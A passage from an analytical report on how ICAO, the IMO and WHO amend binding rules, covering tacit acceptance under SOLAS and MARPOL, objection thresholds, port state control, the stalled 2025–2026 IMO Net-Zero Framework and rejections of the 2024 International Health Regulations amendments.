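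The position of the United States is uncertain for other reasons. Carbon Pulse's *US airlines set for huge share of 2024 CORSIA carbon offset demand* (2026) reports that US airlines produced over 55 million tonnes of the 2024 emissions that fall under the offsetting rules, and that analysts doubted whether the airlines would take part. The US government walked out of talks on a carbon price for shipping in April 2025, but Tim Johnson of the Aviation Environment Federation, a British campaign group, told GreenAir News before the 2025 Assembly that he expected the US to stay committed to ICAO. At the Assembly, the US transport secretary attacked ICAO's priorities and other countries' plans for ticket taxes but, according to ATAG, did not attack CORSIA. An opinion piece in CleanTechnica (2026) suggests that President Trump has not been hostile to the scheme because it requires almost nothing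 of American airlines.

The EU wanted a stronger scheme and has departed from CORSIA in the other direction. Its emissions trading system requires airlines to surrender an allowance for each tonne they emit on flights within the European Economic Area (the EU with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). In the differences agreed in October 2025, EU governments told ICAO that this system replaces CORSIA credits on those flights and on flights between the area and Britain or Switzerland. They also accept credits only from countries that belong to both the Paris Agreement and CORSIA, which rules out projects in the United States now that it has left the agreement. The legal ground in each case is Article 38.

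EU governments labelled both differences Category A. The European Commission's figures support this label for the trading system. Airlines emitted 49.1 million tonnes on flights within the area in 2022 and received free allowances for 23.1 million, so they had to pay for the remaining 26 million or so. CORSIA would have required offsets for about 5 million tonnes in 2024 on the flights that the European system already covers. The figures are for different years, but the gap is wide. Even so, the label is debatable. The Commission's draft described these flights as not subject to CORSIA's offsetting requirements, but the final text treats surrendering EU allowances as a way of fulfilling them. ICAO describes Category B as covering another means of compliance.

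The dispute grew in July 2026, when the European Commission proposed to widen its system from 2029. The EU is considering extending it to destinations within 5,000 kilometres of Frankfurt. ICAO objected that airlines could pay twice for the same emissions and that CORSIA, the only global scheme, would suffer. It could do little more than object and encourage its members to keep supporting CORSIA, because a state does not need ICAO's approval to be stricter than a Standard.

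## Shipping: how tacit acceptance works at the IMO

The IMO turned to tacit acceptance after six sets of amendments to its main safety treaty, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), had failed to become law. SOLAS sets rules for ship construction, fire protection, lifeboats, radio and navigation. The 1960 version took effect in 1965, and governments adopted amendments to it in 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969, 1971 and 1973. Each set needed acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and according to the IMO, none received it.

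The 1966 amendments dealt with fire safety on passenger ships, about a year after some 90 people died in a fire on the cruise ship *Yarmouth Castle*. Later ones covered such things as navigational equipment, lifejackets, radio and the carriage of grain. Governments had already voted for all of them, so the most likely explanation, as with ICAO's Council seats, is that too few ministries got round to sending in an acceptance.

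Governments eventually put all six sets into a new treaty, the 1974 SOLAS convention, which every state had to join anew. It took effect in May 1980, a year after 25 states with at least half the world's merchant tonnage had joined, so the 1966 fire rules took about fourteen years to come into force. i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, a legal reference work, still lists an October 1971 amendment on the tanks of oil tankers as not in force. Another treaty has long since replaced the oil pollution treaty it was meant to amend.

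The IMO built tacit acceptance into the collision regulations of 1972, the pollution convention of 1973 and the new SOLAS. Its own constitution still changes by explicit acceptance, which gives a rough idea of how long changes to the safety rules might have taken without the tacit procedure. In November 1977, governments adopted a set of constitutional changes that created a committee on technical cooperation. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Amendments to the Convention on the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organisation* (1986) lists acceptances from August 1978 onwards. The Dominican Republic and Mozambique sent theirs on 10 November 1983, and the changes took effect exactly a year later, seven years after adoption. Changes adopted in 1993 took nine years to take effect, according to i-law. A further set, adopted in December 2021, would enlarge the IMO's governing Council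 from 40 members to 52, and i-law lists it as not yet in force.

### Article VIII of SOLAS

Article VIII of the 1974 convention sets out the procedure, and i-law reproduces it in full. A party proposes an amendment, and the IMO sends it to all its members and all SOLAS parties at least six months before the Maritime Safety Committee considers it. Every party may take part, even if it is not an IMO member.

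Adopting a rule requires a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting, and at least a third of all parties must be present. SOLAS has about 168 parties, so about 56 must attend. If only 56 attended and all of them voted, 38 governments could adopt a rule for everyone, and abstentions would lower that number. These are theoretical cases, because the committee normally works by consensus.

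The period for objections begins when the IMO sends the adopted text to governments. By default, the amendment counts as accepted after two years. The committee can set a different period, of at least one year, by another two-thirds vote when it adopts the text. The amendment enters into force six months after acceptance, so the process takes 30 months by default and at least 18. With the six months' notice before the vote, even an urgent SOLAS amendment proposed this way takes about two years.

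Objections block an amendment for every party if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets together make up at least half the world fleet's gross tonnage (a measure of ships' internal volume). Otherwise, the amendment binds every party except those that objected. An objector can later withdraw its objection and be bound by the amendment.

Article VIII also lets a government that accepts an amendment but cannot meet its date exempt itself for up to a year, or longer if the committee allowed for that at adoption. The government must do this before the amendment enters into force. i-law records two such cases. Egypt took an extra year to apply amendments adopted in December 1992, and Panama exempted itself until January 1997 from one regulation that applied elsewhere from January 1996. ICAO has no equivalent, and a state that needs more time there files a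 difference, which has no fixed end date.

Two other provisions affect how far an amendment reaches. A state that joins SOLAS late is bound by the treaty as amended, so it cannot choose among earlier changes. Unless an amendment provides otherwise, new rules on a ship's structure apply only to ships whose keels are laid after the rules enter into force. Merchant ships often trade for 25 years or more, so a structural rule can be in force everywhere while most of the fleet still follows the old one.

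The articles of SOLAS, and Chapter I of its annex, which deals with surveys and certificates, can change only by explicit acceptance. Two-thirds of the parties must accept an amendment before it takes effect, and it then binds only those that accepted it. In 1988 the IMO wanted to put the inspections required by different treaties on one timetable, which meant changing Chapter I. It used a separate protocol that states had to ratify, and the protocol took effect in February 2000.

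### MARPOL's shorter timetable

The International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL) limits the oil, chemicals, sewage, garbage and exhaust gases that ships release. Under its Article 16, as under SOLAS, a proposed amendment circulates for six months before the vote and needs a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting. The period for objections must be at least ten months, rather than a year as under SOLAS. An amendment enters into force six months after it counts as accepted, so the IMO usually allows sixteen months between adopting a MARPOL amendment and its entry into force.

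Parties can collectively block an amendment slightly more easily than under SOLAS. Objections from one-third of them are enough, whereas SOLAS requires more than one-third. The tonnage threshold is the same, at half the world fleet.

Article 16 also has two provisions for restoring explicit acceptance. Under one, when the committee adopts an amendment to an annex, it can decide that the change will take effect only after two-thirds of the parties, with at least half the world's tonnage, have accepted it. The United States asked for this in the 2025 dispute over shipping's climate rules, according to Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper.

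The other provision lets an individual party declare, before an amendment to an annex enters into force, that it will be bound only once it has given its express approval. The party's silence then no longer counts as consent, though everyone else's still does. The United States made such a declaration for the 1992 amendments that required double hulls on oil tankers. Congress had already passed its own double-hull law in 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and the IMO's version accepted an alternative design that the American law did not. The amendments entered into force for the other parties in July 1993.

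### How few flags could block a rule

A ship's flag state is the country where its owner registers it, and the ship has that country's nationality. Many owners register abroad, in countries with low taxes and simple paperwork, and these countries' registers have grown far larger than their own shipping industries. A threshold based on tonnage therefore gives a few small states a lot of influence.

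In early 2025, Liberia had about 17 percent of the world's gross tonnage, Panama about 15 percent and the Marshall Islands about 12 percent. Their combined share, roughly 44 percent, was just short of what they would need to block an amendment. Adding Singapore, with about 7 percent, would bring them to 51 percent. Adding China instead would bring them to about 57 percent if Hong Kong's register counted as part of its fleet. Four governments could therefore stop an amendment to SOLAS, or to most parts of MARPOL, even if every other party wanted it.

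The three largest registers could also make it very hard for other flags to block an amendment on tonnage, simply by not objecting. The other flags have about 56 percent of the tonnage, so flags with nearly nine-tenths of that share would have to object.

Governments without large fleets have to reach the other threshold, which is based on the number of parties that object. MARPOL had 162 parties in December 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *International Maritime Organization*, so 54 objections would be enough. Under SOLAS it would take 57. The states with most of the ships can therefore stop a rule, but so can a large minority of governments, even if they have no ships.

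Shipping rules are on paper far easier to block than aviation rules, because a block at ICAO needs 97 governments. The tonnage threshold made sense for the IMO, since a safety rule that half the world's fleet ignored would achieve little. SOLAS had also needed the same fleets to enter into force.

The fleet shares change whenever owners move their ships to another flag. They also do not show who profits from the ships, since the owners are often Greek, Chinese or Japanese. A government with a large register earns fees from those owners, so it has a reason to listen to them when deciding whether to object to a rule.

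### One amendment, from fuel blends to law

An IMO amendment goes through five stages, which a guide from Shanghai Maritime University abbreviates as "4a1e": agree, approve, adopt, accept, enter into force. A technical sub-committee agrees on a draft, its parent committee approves it, and the committee usually adopts it at its next session. The sub-committee can improve the text between approval and adoption. The dates for acceptance and entry into force are set at adoption.

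A recent change to the SOLAS rules on ships' fuel went through all five. The flashpoint of fuel oil is the lowest temperature at which its vapour can catch fire, and SOLAS had long required a flashpoint of at least 60°C for fuel on most ships. When a much lower limit on sulphur in fuel took effect in January 2020, suppliers began selling new blends, and shipowners feared that some would be too flammable. A ship's crew cannot easily test the flashpoint before the fuel is on board.

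| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| June 2019 | The Maritime Safety Committee agrees a plan of work on fuel safety and issues voluntary interim measures |
| April 2022 | The committee approves the draft amendment |
| November 2022 | The committee adopts it |
| 1 July 2025 | The amendment counts as accepted |
| 1 January 2026 | Entry into force |

Suppliers must now declare, before delivery, that their fuel meets the flashpoint rule. Under the text in IMO's *January 2026 Supplement* (2026), governments undertake to report every confirmed case of a supplier breaking the rule, so that the IMO can pass the information on. They also undertake to act against suppliers as appropriate.

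The change took about six and a half years, more than twice as long as ICAO needed for its two weather definitions. Drafting took almost three of those years. Adoption followed approval by a little over six months, about the minimum that Article VIII allows for circulation. The change then took almost 38 months to enter into force, although the treaty would have allowed 18.

Some of that time was useful, because tacit acceptance binds a state internationally but does not change its domestic law. In a reply to the Oireachtas (2021), Ireland's parliament, an Irish minister said that amendments need no individual ratification, but that Ireland may still have to pass legislation to give effect to them. Still, the length of the wait depended more on a calendar the IMO had chosen for itself.

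### The four-year cycle

Tacit acceptance brought amendments into force so often that shipowners and governments began to complain. i-law lists SOLAS amendments taking effect on thirteen different dates between 2010 and 2017, often two in a year. Each set could require new equipment, revised manuals and new national regulations, and the rules could change between a ship's design and its completion.

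In the mid-2010s the Maritime Safety Committee therefore decided that SOLAS amendments should normally enter into force only once every four years. The first regular date was 1 January 2020, followed by 1 January 2024 and 1 January 2028. For an amendment to enter into force on one of these dates, the committee must adopt it at least eighteen months earlier, the minimum under Article VIII. According to i-law's list, the committee adopted packages in May 2016, November 2016, June 2017 and May 2018, and all four took effect on 1 January 2020. That was more than three and a half years after the first was adopted and about nineteen months after the last.

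An amendment adopted just after the cut-off takes the longest to come into force. A rule adopted in early July 2018, for example, would have missed the 2020 date and, under the normal cycle, taken effect in January 2024, five and a half years later.

The committee can bring an amendment into force between the regular dates in exceptional circumstances, such as an urgent safety problem. The codes for dangerous goods and solid bulk cargoes follow their own two-year cycle, because the list of substances that ships carry keeps changing. The committee also allowed an extra date of 1 January 2026, halfway through the current cycle, which it used for the fuel amendment. In November 2022, the same session adopted both that amendment and a new SOLAS chapter on ships that carry industrial personnel, such as wind-farm technicians. The new chapter took effect on 1 July 2024, eighteen months before the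 fuel rule.

Even with an exception, the committee cannot shorten the wait before an amendment takes effect below the treaty's minimum. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge after leaving port with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. The committee adopted the first amendments on ferry safety in April 1988, and they took effect eighteen months later, on 22 October 1989. ICAO, by contrast, imposed its ban on lithium batteries as cargo within 39 days. To act faster, the IMO has to ask governments to apply a rule voluntarily before it becomes binding.

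The cycle makes the rules more predictable but less up to date. This is probably less of a problem in shipping than in most industries, because a ship takes years to design and build and then stays in service for decades.

### How often governments object

Governments rarely object to amendments, and there is no known case of objections under tacit acceptance reaching either threshold. i-law lists 58 entries for SOLAS amendments adopted between 1981 and 2018, all with a date of entry into force. Its notes mention only one objection, which the United Kingdom made in December 1993 to one of two sets of amendments adopted in April 1992. That set still took effect in October 1994. The only other cases are the two temporary exemptions, for Egypt and Panama.

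This list somewhat overstates the procedure's success because it would leave out any amendment that was blocked. It is also a guide to the treaty text, not a full register of objections. Still, dozens of amendments have taken effect under tacit acceptance, whereas all six sets of amendments to the 1960 convention, which required explicit acceptance, failed.

A government's best chance to stop a rule comes earlier, in the committee. The committee changes drafts to accommodate states with strong objections, and it usually drops or postpones a proposal that large flag states oppose. The thresholds probably influence these talks even though nobody has reached them. A delegation from one of the biggest registers does not need to file an objection if the others know that it could block the rule with three partners.

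Amendments on ship-tracking data may test the tonnage threshold. Most large ships report their position by satellite through long-range identification and tracking (LRIT). *Maritime Safety at the IMO*, a report from the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, describes a decision to give coastal states free access to the basic data on ships within 1,000 nautical miles of their coasts. The cost now discourages them from using the data, including for search and rescue. The committee had approved the necessary SOLAS amendments but not yet adopted them, and some states had entered reservations. The institute warned that these could keep the amendments from meeting the tonnage criteria. Reservations at this stage are not formal objections, which states can make only after adoption.

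### Why a shipowner gains little from an objection

In principle, opt-outs by individual states could ruin the system. A ship on the high seas is under the jurisdiction of its flag state alone, with few exceptions. States set their own conditions for registering ships, as Abashidze (2025) notes in *The Mandatory Nature of International Maritime Organization Conventions*. The law of the sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but no treaty has defined the term effectively. An international tribunal has also held that the lack of such a link does not entitle other states to refuse to recognise a ship's nationality. A government could therefore object to an expensive rule and advertise its flag to owners who wanted to avoid the cost. Other states would then lose registrations unless they objected too.

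Port inspections remove most of the incentive. Merchant ships have to call at ports, where the local government has authority over them. Inspectors there check foreign ships against the international rules, a practice known as port state control. They normally accept a valid certificate from the flag state. If they have clear grounds to believe a ship does not match its certificate, SOLAS requires them to stop it from sailing until it can do so without danger to the people on board. A detained ship earns nothing while its owner pays for the repairs.

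Nine regional agreements coordinate these inspections, including the Paris agreement for Europe and the North Atlantic and the Tokyo agreement for Asia and the Pacific. The United States Coast Guard runs its own programme. Members of the regional agreements share their results, so a ship that fails in one port is likely to be inspected in the next. Under the Paris and Tokyo agreements, flags whose ships often fail also go on a published list, and ships flying those flags are inspected more often.

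Inspectors apply a rule called "no more favourable treatment". MARPOL requires its parties to hold ships from non-party states to the convention's requirements as far as necessary to deny them an advantage over other ships, and the 1988 SOLAS protocol has a similar clause. Under MARPOL, a party that declines an amendment to an annex also counts as a non-party for that amendment. The objecting state need not apply the new rule, but its ships may still have to meet it in the ports of states that accepted it.

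SOLAS achieves much the same result through its certificates. Article VIII lets parties that accepted an amendment refuse to recognise an objector's certificates on matters the amendment covers. If a flag state objected to a new fire rule, inspectors in those countries could disregard its fire safety certificates and examine the ship, while still accepting its other certificates. A state that only takes the one-year exemption keeps full recognition, so a government that needs more time has good reason to use the exemption instead of objecting.

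When France joined SOLAS, it entered a reservation, quoted by i-law, calling this clause contrary to international law and refusing to recognise its use against French ships. The reservation could help France in a legal argument, but it would not solve the immediate problem of a French shipowner whose vessel was stuck in a foreign port.

Suppose a flag state objected to a rule requiring a new alarm on tankers. An owner under that flag could save money by leaving the alarm out only if the ship never visited a port where inspectors insisted on it. Most tankers need access to many countries over their working lives, and their owners want to be able to sell them, so nearly all would fit the alarm. *Promoting Maritime Treaty Ratification* (2025), by the International Chamber of Shipping, the main global association of shipowners, reports that governments apply SOLAS and MARPOL across virtually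 the entire merchant fleet. Most owners who have already paid to comply also want competitors to face the same cost.

Port state control works less well for some rules than for others. An inspector can see whether a lifeboat or an alarm is on board, but has to rely on logbooks and samples for what a ship discharged or burned in mid-ocean. Ships that trade only between countries opposed to a rule may never meet an inspector who enforces it. An objection also weakens enforcement more when the objecting state has large ports. Ships from a small flag state that objected would still need to visit ports in Europe, China and the United States. If China or the United States objected, ships trading there could ignore the rule on many voyages, whatever flag they flew, because only their own flag state would be left to enforce it.

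## Shipping: the Net-Zero Framework and the limits of tacit acceptance

In 2025 the IMO tried to use tacit acceptance for a much bigger change than a new alarm or a fuel declaration. Its Net-Zero Framework would require ships to use steadily cleaner fuel and charge those that fell short. Governments approved the draft in April 2025 and were due to adopt it that October, but had not done so by December 2026. Opponents stopped the framework at adoption, so the period for objections has not begun.

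### A fuel standard with a price attached

The framework would limit a ship's greenhouse gas fuel intensity, meaning its emissions per unit of energy used over a year, including emissions from producing the fuel as well as burning it. The limit would fall every year. The current average intensity is 93.3 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule, according to IMO. The rules would cover ocean-going ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce over 85 percent of shipping's emissions.

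Each year would have a stricter limit and a looser one. A ship would pay a lower price for emissions between the two limits and a higher price for emissions above the looser one. Owners could also cover excess emissions with surplus units from ships that had done better than required. The payments would go into an IMO-run fund that would reward ships using very clean fuels and help developing countries.

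The drafters put all this into a new chapter of MARPOL's Annex VI, which deals with air pollution and already contained rules on ships' energy efficiency. Because the framework was an amendment to an annex, it could enter into force by tacit acceptance sixteen months after adoption, without having to wait for ratifications as a separate treaty would.

The Marine Environment Protection Committee approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16. China, India, Brazil and the EU countries voted in favour, and Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Russia led the opposition. About 25 governments abstained, including Pacific island states, which had wanted a flat levy on all shipping emissions and objected to how the compromise was made. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by BIMCO, a large shipowners' association, called the support "less than impressive".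 Still, the draft won 80 percent of the votes cast, and adoption needs only two-thirds.

### Threats before the vote

The United States did not vote in April because it had walked out during the meeting. On 9 April it urged other governments to reconsider and warned of "reciprocal measures", according to a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025). Four US government departments repeated the threat in a joint statement in August. Bloomberg's *US Weighs Tariffs If Global Ship Emissions Charges Are Approved* (2025) reported that by early September a State Department spokesperson had named tariffs, visa restrictions and port levies as possible responses if the framework passed. Just before the October session, the United States published a longer list that included sanctions and restrictions on access to American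 ports, and said it would target countries that sponsored the framework.

Several governments then changed position. China and India, which had voted for approval in April, voted in October to postpone the decision. Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea, which had also supported the framework in April, abstained, according to *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework*, by CIMAC, an association of engine makers. Tristan Smith, who studies shipping and energy at University College London (UCL), told the Baltic Exchange that the American threats had changed governments' positions.

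Smith wants strong climate rules for shipping, but the timing supports this reading. Threats are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. China has less reason than most to give way to American tariffs, and Greece and Cyprus have large shipowning industries with their own views on fuel costs. Some governments also had specific complaints about the text. King & Spalding's *Impacts of Postponed IMO Vote on Global Carbon Pricing Rules on Shipping* (2025), another law firm's analysis, mentions worries that the text left too many later decisions to the IMO's staff, with too few controls by states. The United States, Saudi Arabia and six other countries had submitted a study arguing that the framework would raise commodity prices.

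### How the October session ended

The committee met in London from 14 to 17 October 2025 to adopt the framework. Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions* reports that the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed replacing tacit acceptance with explicit acceptance. Many states supported this, and others insisted on the usual procedure. According to the *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025) from LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship register, the group preparing the final text included both procedures as options. The full committee never reviewed that text.

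On the last day, Brazil asked for a vote on adoption. Saudi Arabia then moved to adjourn the session for a year, which Vanuatu's climate minister said was first Singapore's idea. Seas At Risk's *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation* (2025), an account by a group that campaigned for the framework, describes some confusion until the IMO's lawyers explained that a procedural motion takes precedence over a vote on substance. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions.

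It is hard to say whether the framework would otherwise have passed. Seas At Risk thinks the United States turned to procedure midweek because it could see it was losing. The Ammonia Energy Association, a trade body for one of the possible new fuels, says in *IMO* that neither side had a winning majority. But more than a third of the votes cast would have been enough to defeat the framework.

The adjournment vote doesn't settle the matter either, because more governments could take part in it than could have voted on the framework. Every IMO member may vote on whether to adjourn, but only the 108 parties to Annex VI may vote on adopting an amendment to it. Since 127 governments voted or abstained on the motion to adjourn, at least 19 of them would have had no vote on the framework.

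### Why the fight came before adoption

Opponents could have let the framework pass and tried to block it afterwards. The table compares what they would have needed at each stage, using the IMO's thresholds and its figure of 108 parties.

| Stage | Whose position counts | What would stop or delay the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Motion to adjourn | All IMO members present and voting | A simple majority for adjourning |
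| Vote on adoption | Annex VI parties present and voting | More than a third of votes against: 37 if all 108 vote, fewer if some abstain |
| Tacit acceptance | All Annex VI parties | Objections from 36 parties, or from parties with half the world's tonnage |
| Explicit acceptance | All Annex VI parties | 37 parties failing to accept, or acceptances covering less than half the world's tonnage |

At full attendance, the number of governments needed to defeat the framework is almost the same before and after adoption, but the rules at each stage treat a government that would rather not take sides differently. Suppose 66 parties were ready to vote for adoption and 30 against. The framework would pass with 69 percent. If threats persuaded eight of the supporters to abstain, the vote would be 58 to 30, or 66 percent, just short of the two-thirds needed to pass. If the same eight governments had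 wavered after adoption and stayed silent, their silence would have counted as acceptance. The United States would have had to persuade them to send the IMO formal objections, and persuade enough others to do the same to bring the total to 36.

Opting out individually would not have helped the opponents much either, even without port inspections. Most countries receive most of their imports on foreign-registered ships, which would still have been bound by the framework. A government worried about import prices therefore had to stop the framework for everyone, and the adoption vote was its best chance. Tacit acceptance may also make governments fight harder over adoption, because those that lose the vote are bound unless they act.

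This is only one case, and an unusual one, because few shipping rules would move so much money or provoke threats of sanctions. We also can't tell from it whether opponents could have blocked the framework collectively, either with 36 objectors or with objections from a few of the countries with the largest ship registers.

### Sixteen months written into the text

Requiring explicit acceptance would also have affected the framework's timetable. The drafters had assumed that it would enter into force sixteen months after adoption, and had set fixed dates soon afterwards. Adoption in October 2025 would have meant entry into force in March 2027, according to the International Chamber of Shipping's submission to the session, *Support for adoption of IMO Net Zero Framework* (2025). Ships' first year of monitoring was to begin on 1 January 2028.

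Under explicit acceptance, nobody could have known when or whether the framework would become law. At least 72 parties with half the world's tonnage would have had to accept it. Parties to Annex VI have just over 97 percent of the tonnage. If Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, which have roughly 44 percent, had never replied, governments with nearly all of the remaining 53 percent would have had to accept. The SOLAS amendments of the 1960s and early 1970s had failed under a similar requirement, even though nobody had threatened governments over them.

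Late acceptance would also have caused a legal problem. If the 72nd acceptance had arrived in 2031, the framework would have entered into force with limits for years that had already passed. BIMCO could not say whether such requirements would apply, and thought some might be retroactive. Governments that wanted explicit acceptance would therefore have needed to change the dates too, for example by counting them from entry into force.

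The year's adjournment had a similar effect on its own, making the text unusable as it stood. With adoption in October 2026, the text could not have entered into force before 1 March 2028, two months after monitoring was supposed to start.

The committee came close to voting on which acceptance procedure to use, but the motion to adjourn came first and the vote never happened. BIMCO thought this was the most important point for shipowners, who rely on tacit acceptance to know when a rule will apply. It argued that because the committee made no decision, it set no precedent, and later amendments can go through in the ordinary way. Bureau Veritas, a company that inspects and certifies ships, says in its report *Marine environment protection committee* that the challenge to tacit acceptance "crystallised the divide" between delegates.

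### Does a levy belong in an annex?

The opponents' legal argument has two parts, and the first is about consent. States that joined Annex VI agreed to let a committee update rules on air pollution from ships, and they might reasonably have expected limits on sulphur or standards for engines. But they did not obviously agree that their silence could commit their ships to paying into an international fund. On this view, MARPOL's option of explicit acceptance is meant for payments of this kind.

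The second part goes further and concerns scope. In November 2026 several delegations argued that any mechanism with mandatory contributions falls outside Annex VI and needs a separate legal instrument, according to unnamed delegates who spoke to Lasek (2026) for *Conventional Fuels the Only Winner*, an article for the marine fuel news service Ship & Bunker. Lasek points out that a state can use this argument against the framework whatever prices and targets it sets. Explicit acceptance would not answer the argument, because the way governments accept an amendment does not change whether it falls within the annex's scope.

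Supporters rely on Article 16, which requires an amendment to an annex to relate to the annex's substance and be consistent with MARPOL's articles. *The Legality of Revenue Disbursement from an Economic Measure* (Sheeran, 2024) argues that an emissions price can meet both conditions because its main purpose is to cut pollution from ships and the money it raises is secondary. Sheeran concludes that the committee could even let some of the money go to climate projects outside shipping. The paper came out before governments had settled the framework's design, and Sheeran works for Opportunity Green, an environmental group that supports strong rules. But the IMO's own legal division had also advised that MARPOL could be used for an economic measure if the parties so decided. Supporters add that the IMO has amended its main treaties by tacit acceptance for about fifty years.

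The supporters seem to have the better argument on scope. Annex VI already regulates ships' energy efficiency, and a charge that applies only above an emissions limit is closely tied to that limit. The IMO rejects the label "global carbon tax" on similar grounds, arguing that ships that meet the standard pay nothing and that no national treasury receives the money.

The consent argument is harder to dismiss, because it does not depend on the amendment being unlawful. World Bank analysis cited by Sheeran estimated that a carbon price on shipping could raise $40 billion to $60 billion a year. The framework would probably raise less, because it would charge only for emissions above its limits, but even a fraction of that is a lot of money to collect by a procedure designed for technical changes. The draft also left who would allocate the fund, and for what, to guidelines that governments had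 not yet written, so states could not know in full what they would be accepting by staying silent.

### From one text to another

Governments returned to the framework at the committee's regular meeting from 27 April to 1 May 2026, where nearly 100 delegations spoke. According to *IMO Net Zero Framework survives assault but adoption remains uncertain* (Schandert, 2026), 55 countries supported the framework and its carbon price, while 51 wanted to reopen or weaken it. These were statements, not votes, and some speakers may not have been parties to Annex VI. If all 106 had voted on adoption, supporters would have needed 71 votes.

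UCL researchers nevertheless found that five countries that had voted to adjourn in October now supported the framework, as did ten that had abstained or taken no position. Only two had moved the other way. This suggests that some governments' October votes reflected timing or pressure rather than a settled objection. Opponents were also divided. Seven countries supported Japan's proposal to remove the carbon price, while 24 supported an Argentine-led proposal to remove both the price and the fund.

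The committee arranged two rounds of working-group talks and provisionally set 4 December for resuming the adjourned session. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) reported that the framework came through the first round in September largely intact, despite a push by the United States and several oil producers to weaken it. The November round ended without an agreed text. According to a UCL summary quoted in *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (Ship & Bunker, 2026), most states that spoke still backed a central fund, cash rewards for clean fuels and the two limits. A smaller group, mainly oil producers, wanted a single limit. Other opponents' demands included no central carbon price, no IMO-run fund and a trial period before any enforcement.

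The committee's next regular meeting began on 30 November. That morning the IMO extended it to Friday 4 December, using the day reserved for the adjourned session. This ruled out adoption that week, because governments had received the amendments for adoption only at the adjourned session (Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026)). The adjourned session did not reconvene.

IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez said there had been no vote because member states were looking for a compromise that would bring countries together. Forcing a decision at the expense of unity, he said, could complicate the later work of writing guidelines, putting the rules into national law, and setting up verification and certification (Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). The IMO has no inspectors of its own, so a rule would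 be much weaker if major port states refused to enforce it. But waiting for unity also gives determined opponents more influence than the treaty's two-thirds rule does. Supporters may not have had two-thirds anyway, so a vote could have ended in a formal defeat.

The committee instead agreed on an outline for a new text, which governments will negotiate in April 2027. It starts with a single emissions limit, which splits into two at a date still to be decided. A new option, based on an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq, would let companies invest in cleaner shipping projects instead of paying into the fund. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) points out that companies could earn a return on these investments, and so profit from missing their targets. Tonga attached a statement warning that the outline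 only postponed the main disputes.

Under the outline, the rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than first planned, and ships would have to comply from January 2030. The timetable is tight because MARPOL requires a proposal to be circulated for six months before a vote. If governments settle the text in April 2027 and it counts as a new proposal, they could adopt it in October at the earliest. The rules could then enter into force sixteen months later, in February 2029.

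### The amendments that waited

The dispute also delayed changes that hardly anyone opposed. The IMO had put the framework into a complete revision of Annex VI, together with three additional amendments. One would create an emission control area in the North-East Atlantic, where ships would have to meet tighter limits on sulphur, nitrogen oxides and soot. The others dealt with engines that can run on more than one setting and with the IMO's collection of fuel data. The October 2025 session adjourned before adopting anything. BIMCO described the three additional amendments as "hostage" amendments and expected governments to separate them from the framework.

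The committee adopted the emission control area at its next regular meeting, in spring 2026, while still split almost evenly over the framework. The area takes effect in 2028.

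## Health: the International Health Regulations and the rejections of the 2024 amendments

A government that wants to stop a WHO rule for everyone has to do so before the World Health Assembly, where all WHO members sit, adopts it. After that, each state can refuse the rule only for itself, and the rule binds every state that does not refuse it, however many do. In 2025 eleven governments, including those of the United States, Germany and Brazil, refused a package of amendments that the Assembly had adopted by consensus a year earlier.

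### The power in WHO's constitution

Article 21 of the WHO constitution allows the Assembly to adopt binding regulations on five subjects: quarantine and other measures against the international spread of disease; the naming of diseases and causes of death; standards for diagnostic procedures; standards for the safety and strength of medicines in international trade; and the advertising and labelling of those medicines. Unlike ICAO's list, this one has no catch-all clause. The Assembly can adopt a regulation by a simple majority of the members voting, though it prefers consensus.

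Under Article 22, a regulation comes into force for every member after due notice, except those that send WHO's Director-General a rejection or reservation within the period stated in the notice. Other WHO treaties ordinarily require ratification. Munoz Tellez (2025), in *New Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, contrasts the regulations with the Pandemic Agreement, which the Assembly adopted under a different article in May 2025 and which cannot enter into force until states ratify it.

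The Assembly has used Article 21 for only two sets of rules, one on naming diseases and the other on stopping their spread. The second began as the International Sanitary Regulations of 1951 and became the International Health Regulations in 1969. By the SARS outbreak of 2003, the regulations required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Governments rewrote them in 2005 to cover any event that could spread disease across borders. Since June 2007, states have had to tell WHO about such events within 24 hours of assessing them, maintain "core capacities" such as laboratories and surveillance, and avoid needless interference with travel and trade.

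### Rejections, reservations and extra time

Under Article 61 of the Regulations, a state rejects an amendment by writing to the Director-General before the deadline. A late rejection has no effect. The state need not give a reason, and other states cannot block the rejection. It can withdraw the rejection at any time, and the amendment then normally binds it from the day WHO receives the withdrawal.

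Refusing only part of an amendment is harder. Article 62 treats this as a reservation, which must be compatible with the Regulations' object and purpose. The Director-General asks the other parties whether they object, and they have three months to reply. If fewer than a third object, the reservation stands and the rest of the amendment binds the state that made it. With 196 parties, the process continues only if at least 66 object.

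If that many object, the Director-General invites the state to consider withdrawing the reservation within three months. A state that refuses can ask for an expert committee's opinion, and the Assembly then votes. If a majority finds the reservation incompatible with the Regulations' purpose, the amendment stays out of force for that state until it withdraws the reservation. The other governments can therefore stop a state from accepting the amendment with a reservation, but they cannot impose the full text on it, so at worst the state is left where it would have been if it had simply rejected the amendment.

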